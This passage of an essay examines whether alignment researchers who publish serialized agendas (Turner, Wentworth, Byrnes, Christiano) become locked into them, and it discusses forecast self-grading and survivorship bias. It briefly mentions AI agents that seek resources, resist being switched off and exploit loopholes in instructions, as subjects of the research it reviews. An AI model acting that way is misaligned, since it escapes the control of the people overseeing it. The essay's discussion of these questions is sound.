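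He left shard theory much sooner. He worked on it from February to December 2022, and his website lists a series of twelve posts, but at the end of the year he switched to experiments because AI was moving quickly and he wanted to have a concrete effect. He was also tired of arguing on LessWrong, and a colleague, Andrew Critch, had persuaded him that arguing online achieved little. None of these reasons was a doubt about the theory, which he still thought broadly correct in October 2024. Anyone who tracked only his projects would have wrongly concluded that he had abandoned a second belief.

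By then Turner had become more critical of the power-seeking papers because they treat the reward in a training process as the agent's goal, which he now thought was a mistake. He admitted to sometimes fantasising about retracting the best known of them in case it misled people. He also wrote that AI had developed differently from what he imagined between 2018 and 2021, when he expected it to take longer and to develop through robotics and simulated games. His website now has a warning that many posts in the follow-up series contain the mistake about rewards. By 2026 he was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and his LessWrong profile had a note that he didn't use the site much any more.

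### Wentworth's yearly plan

John Wentworth has posted an account of his plan for alignment around the end of each year since 2021. His later posts update the version in *The Plan* (johnswentworth, 2023), where he proposed that researchers first sort out their confusions about agency and abstraction well enough to understand what goes on inside an AI system. They would then look through the system's internal concepts for a good one to aim it at, and redirect its own search for solutions towards that concept.

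Most of his research concerns natural abstraction, the idea that some ways of summarising the world suit it so well that very different minds would arrive at them. His usual example is a box of gas. The molecules collide chaotically, which soon wipes out any useful information about their individual movements. After that, only the energy, volume and number of particles help predict what the gas will do, whether the one predicting is a physicist, an alien or a superintelligence. If human concepts were natural in this sense, an AI system would probably have them too, and researchers could look for them.

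Wentworth worked mainly on natural latents in 2023 and 2024. These are summaries that can be recovered from many different parts of a system and that account for what the parts have in common, as temperature does for a gas. He posted his next update, *The Plan* (2025), on the last day of 2024. He wrote that the plan hadn't changed much in recent years, but that his main focus had shifted. He regards natural latents as a real foothold, perhaps the only rigorous one so far, and is now looking for the next. He called that search wide open and listed what the existing theory can't do. For example, it can identify which variables belong in a high-level law, but not the law itself.

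A commenter on the 2025 post argued that concepts such as love and humour may be natural for humans because of how human minds work, so researchers might not find them in an AI system. The commenter also thought that Wentworth's progress had been slow given how close he had said he was, and that he was trying to build a general theory from too few examples, but admitted to not having followed the work in detail since the summer of 2024.

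It is hard to tell what would make Wentworth give up the plan. He presents it as the middle of a range of possible plans, and natural abstraction as the obstacle that most of them run into, so the case for his research survives if one plan fails. The case also wouldn't change much if powerful AI arrived sooner than he expects, because he thinks humans will still need enough understanding to tell real progress from AI-generated "slop", and he means to keep working on foundations until very late. This may be good planning, since research that helps many plans is worth more than research that helps one, but it also means that very few events would count against the agenda.

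Wentworth has his own theory of why other researchers persist. *The Field of AI Alignment*, his late-2024 essay, describes two imaginary researchers. Alice works on something hard, realises she is getting nowhere and stops. Bob works on something easy and gets results, so he feels he is making progress and funders keep paying him. Over time the field fills up with people like Bob. This model explains persistence without assuming that researchers are bound by their earlier posts. It ought to apply to Wentworth too, since he has results to show and has kept going. He and his critics disagree about whether natural latents address a real bottleneck, and his persistence doesn't settle that question.

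### Byrnes and brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes published *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* in 2022. He assumes that somebody will one day build AGI that learns on the same principles as the human brain, and asks how people could use it safely. He posted one instalment a week from January, told readers in *intro to brain like agi safety series halfway point* that he had finished 7 of 15, and posted the last in May. Compliance research would predict that an author who had announced a number would finish, but he might also have finished because he had enough material for the remaining eight posts.

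*Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* opens with definitions and motivation, covers neuroscience in posts 2 to 7, and applies it to AI safety from post 8. One premise of the neuroscience posts is that the cortex learns from scratch, while older parts of the brain supply inborn drives such as hunger and a liking for company. Byrnes argues that AGI built this way would have a place in its code for such drives, and that nobody knows what to put there to keep the system from being callously indifferent to people. Many evolutionary psychologists reject the premise about the cortex, and if they are right, several of the later posts lose their basis.

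In *My AGI safety research* (December 2025), Byrnes wrote that the main threat he worries about is the same as when he was a hobby blogger in 2019. He gave two reasons for not working on large language models. The diplomatic one is that nobody knows what form AGI will take, so somebody should prepare for his scenario. The undiplomatic one is his guess that language models will plateau before reaching AGI, though he acknowledged that they hadn't plateaued yet.

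He has held less firmly to his own solutions. Since at least 2022 he had considered either shaping what the system wants directly or giving it something like human social instincts. He now thinks both have severe problems that may have no solution. He also sees them as two ends of one spectrum, and he dislikes the whole spectrum. He continues because he has no better idea. In 2026 he plans to make progress on the problem or on a proof that it can't be solved, and he invited readers to argue that he should spend his time differently.

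Byrnes deliberately left some comfortable problems for harder ones. His 2024 research was mostly neuroscience, where experiments already exist and every question has an answer. He compared that work to zipping down a street, and 2025, which he spent on alignment itself, to wading through waist-deep mud. Turner, by contrast, says that he stayed with comfortable problems.

Byrnes changed his mind about some things before publishing. A coworker, Seth Herd, found a critical mistake in a draft of two posts on social drives, and Byrnes rethought and rewrote them. Readers learned of it only because he thanked Herd in his end-of-year review. Authors with good early readers will seem to change their minds less often than they do, because their posts show what they thought after those readers corrected them.

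Byrnes revised the whole series in July 2024 and again in January 2026, with a list of changes after each post. He described the second revision in *new version of intro to brain like agi safety*. He rewrote his account of why capable agents tend to seek resources and resist being switched off, clarified what he means by alignment, and set out who accepts the claim about the cortex and who rejects it. He also added a long answer to an objection that hardly existed in 2022, when everyone in AI had seen programs exploit loopholes in their instructions. Since then, language models have begun to follow instructions in a fairly common-sense way, and some people conclude that the problem is solved. Byrnes replies that language models get most of their abilities by imitating humans, and that a brain-like system would not.

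None of the highlighted changes withdraws a central claim of the series, which an observer who suspected lock-in would notice. But the series mainly claims that the problem is unsolved, and each year in which Byrnes fails to solve it is a little more evidence that he is right, whereas failure wouldn't support an author who had promised a solution. Events could seriously damage only one part of his agenda, the guess about language models.

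### Christiano and iterated amplification

Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised Paul Christiano's agenda in March 2018, seven months before Christiano's series began, in a summary that he later posted with Christiano's replies as *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. He found that Christiano's answer to an objection would deal with part of it but seem to make other difficulties worse. He said he couldn't see any concrete version of the whole scheme that worked. Publishing in instalments makes such a problem harder to spot, since each post can answer a difficulty left by the previous one without anyone checking that the answers fit together.

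Christiano went ahead with iterated amplification. In 2019 he was still fairly optimistic about the approach, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He said his view could change depending on whether AI systems became deceptive, how they responded to simple oversight, how much progress alignment research made over the following years, and how human institutions solve similar problems. These factors bear on his optimism about AI in general more than on iterated amplification, so he could not have learned from a bad result which part of the scheme to drop.

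Christiano's later record is mostly a list of jobs. According to the EA Forum's *Paul Christiano*, he led a language-model alignment team at OpenAI and then ran the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In 2024 he went to the US government's AI Safety Institute. Someone on LessWrong asked, *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?* His job changes don't settle that question, because a researcher may take a new job after losing faith in an approach, because others can now carry it on, or because the new job matters more. Of the four cases, his is the one where a change of work is least informative about belief.

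### When an organisation changes course

Garrabrant and Demski's *Embedded Agency* presented MIRI's research programme, which in 2018 was about "deconfusion". *What just happened?*, an outside account of the period, traces it to Nate Soares's 2015 question of which problems would remain unsolved even if the challenge were far simpler. It also recalls a 2018 post in which Yudkowsky warned against drawing direct links from MIRI's research to its uses. An agenda framed this way can't fail for lack of practical use, at least not soon.

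In early 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, which it no longer expected to succeed in time. This doesn't imply that MIRI thought the mathematics was wrong. The decision is also poor evidence about Garrabrant and Demski's views, since researchers can keep their opinions when their institute changes course.

Rohin Shah's *Value Learning* is a similar near miss, because he partly compiled it from other people's posts. He now helps lead the safety team at Google DeepMind. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) explained that the team had become more focused on getting its work into production because AI development had reached its "midgame". Shah's work changed a lot between his 2018 posts and his 2026 job, but the change has little to do with anyone refuting a post.

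### What the four records show about lock-in

The table keeps belief apart from choice of work, because the two came apart in several of the records.

| Author | Series | What he says he believes | What he works on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | *Reframing Impact*, from 2019 | AUP is no use for aligning AGI | Changed in 2022, twice |
| Wentworth | *The Plan*, yearly from 2021 | Plan nearly unchanged | Same problem, new sub-problem |
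| Byrnes | *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, 2022 | Same threat, more doubt about solutions | Same problem, harder part |
| Christiano | *Iterated Amplification*, from 2018 | Fairly optimistic in 2019 | Changed employer at least twice |

Lock-in would make an author resist an objection most when it undermines many earlier posts. Turner faced such an objection. If the reward in training is not the agent's goal, most of his work on power-seeking contains the error, and he had written around two dozen linked posts by the time he stopped. He accepted the objection anyway and put a warning on the old posts. His case shows that an author can retreat from a long series. The series may still have delayed him, since nobody knows when he would have stopped if he had published nothing.

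Turner's timing fits the incentives explanation fairly well. He began to change direction in February 2022, a few months before his doctorate ended, whereas Byrnes has had steady support from the Astera Institute since August 2022 and has kept his agenda. This is the pattern to expect if funding decides when people change direction, but with two people it could easily be a coincidence. Turner also says that the meeting with Pope prompted his change, and doesn't mention the end of his studies.

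All four also held their main idea before the series began. Turner had introduced AUP in a 2018 post, and he wrote *Reframing Impact* because he thought that post had failed to get the idea across. Byrnes had been worried about the same threat for about three years. The series therefore can't have created their attachment to these ideas, though they could have strengthened it. Some of the earlier attachment may also have come from publishing, since Turner and Byrnes had both been blogging before their series.

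Three authors describe a factor that the usual explanations leave out, the lack of a better alternative. Turner suspects he could admit how little hope he had for the older approaches only once he had a new one. Byrnes dislikes both of his solutions and has nothing to replace them with. Wentworth thinks most of the common alternatives to his plan are doomed. On this account, authors leave an agenda when they find something better, and objections alone have much less effect. That can be reasonable, because a research direction with a 5% chance of success is worth pursuing if the others have 1%.

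But it can also hide lock-in, because an author might judge her own agenda fairly and still be too hard on its rivals, so that nothing better ever seems to turn up. To detect this, somebody would have to ask authors and equally informed colleagues who have published no agenda to rate the same alternatives. If the authors rated every alternative but their own lower than the colleagues did, publishing might be the cause, though they may also have published because they already held those views.

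### Forecasts that the forecasters grade

The AI Futures Project, a team of forecasters around Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that describes how AI might develop over the following years. The team republishes its forecasts and grades them, which it did in February, April and August 2026.

Wentworth and Byrnes also have a regular date for revision, since they report every year. Wentworth can change his mind in his December post, and he reports that he mostly hasn't. The forecasters differ in that some of their claims come true or fail by a particular month. When the team grades itself, a reader can see whether its forecast was too fast or too slow, then check whether the next one moves the right way. Nobody can do this for the statement that natural abstraction is the main bottleneck. The reader who measured Wentworth's progress against what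 he had said about being close was trying to grade him in a similar way, but Wentworth had named no result or date to grade.

Even authors who are open about their uncertainty rarely commit to claims that readers could show to be wrong. Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, or maybe more, or maybe less, and jokes that he will take even bets on "between zero and infinity years". This is honest, and he says timing is not his main concern, but no outcome could prove the forecast wrong, so it puts no pressure on him to revise his other views.

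The forecasters' reputation comes from this openness to error, but it deserves some caution. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander mentions having written about Kokotajlo's "eerie accuracy" from 2021 to 2025, but he is hardly a neutral judge because he helped write *AI 2027*. His post introduces the team's new project, on how the arrival of powerful AI could go well. Such a proposal is closer to a research agenda than to a forecast. The team can check whether governments follow it, but if they don't, the team can't check whether it would have worked. The team will then be publishing both forecasts and proposals, and it would be worth watching whether it revises the proposal as readily as its forecast dates.

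Grading could also give a team a reputation for correcting its forecasts, and trying to live up to it may lead the team to make small, frequent changes whether or not the news justifies them. This seems a much milder problem than never changing, and a careful reader could detect it, because revisions that overshoot would tend to be followed by revisions in the opposite direction.

Alignment researchers could copy part of the arrangement without turning their agendas into forecasts. Each December, Wentworth could write which of his listed gaps he expects to close by the following December, with a probability. These predictions would show whether he lowers his expectations after a miss, which his current posts don't show. Repeated misses over several years wouldn't prove the plan wrong, since research is hard to schedule.

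### Who is missing

The four cases include nobody who left without explanation, such as someone who stops posting after the third instalment and takes a job in finance, because the rule requires a public record. This could greatly distort the picture. Suppose 50 people start agendas and 10 keep going. In a survey of scientists who had lost confidence in a finding, 17% had made it public. If the 40 who leave announce it at a similar rate, about 7 would do so. A reader would see 10 people persisting and 7 reversing, and would conclude that most authors stick to their agendas, when four in five had left.

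Announced reversals also get more attention than they deserve as evidence. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* includes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who says he quit his AI safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work, and David Dalrymple, who cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. They are newsworthy because they moved a long way in an unexpected direction. Small changes may be much more common, but a researcher who went from 45% to 40% would not make the news. Turner is in the table for a similar reason, since he wrote frankly and at length about his mistakes, which few people do.

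The two distortions have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is stronger. One could find out by listing every sequence on the Alignment Forum that set out an agenda in, say, 2019, and writing to all the authors, including those who stopped. This would take one person a few weeks. The replies would rely on memory, and some people wouldn't answer, but the list would at least include everyone who began.

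Even a complete list wouldn't show who was right to stay. If language models plateau and someone later builds AGI on the brain's principles, Byrnes will have spent years on a problem that most of his field neglected, and his refusal to follow them will look like good judgment. If they don't plateau, it will look like stubbornness, although his reasons in 2025 are the same either way.
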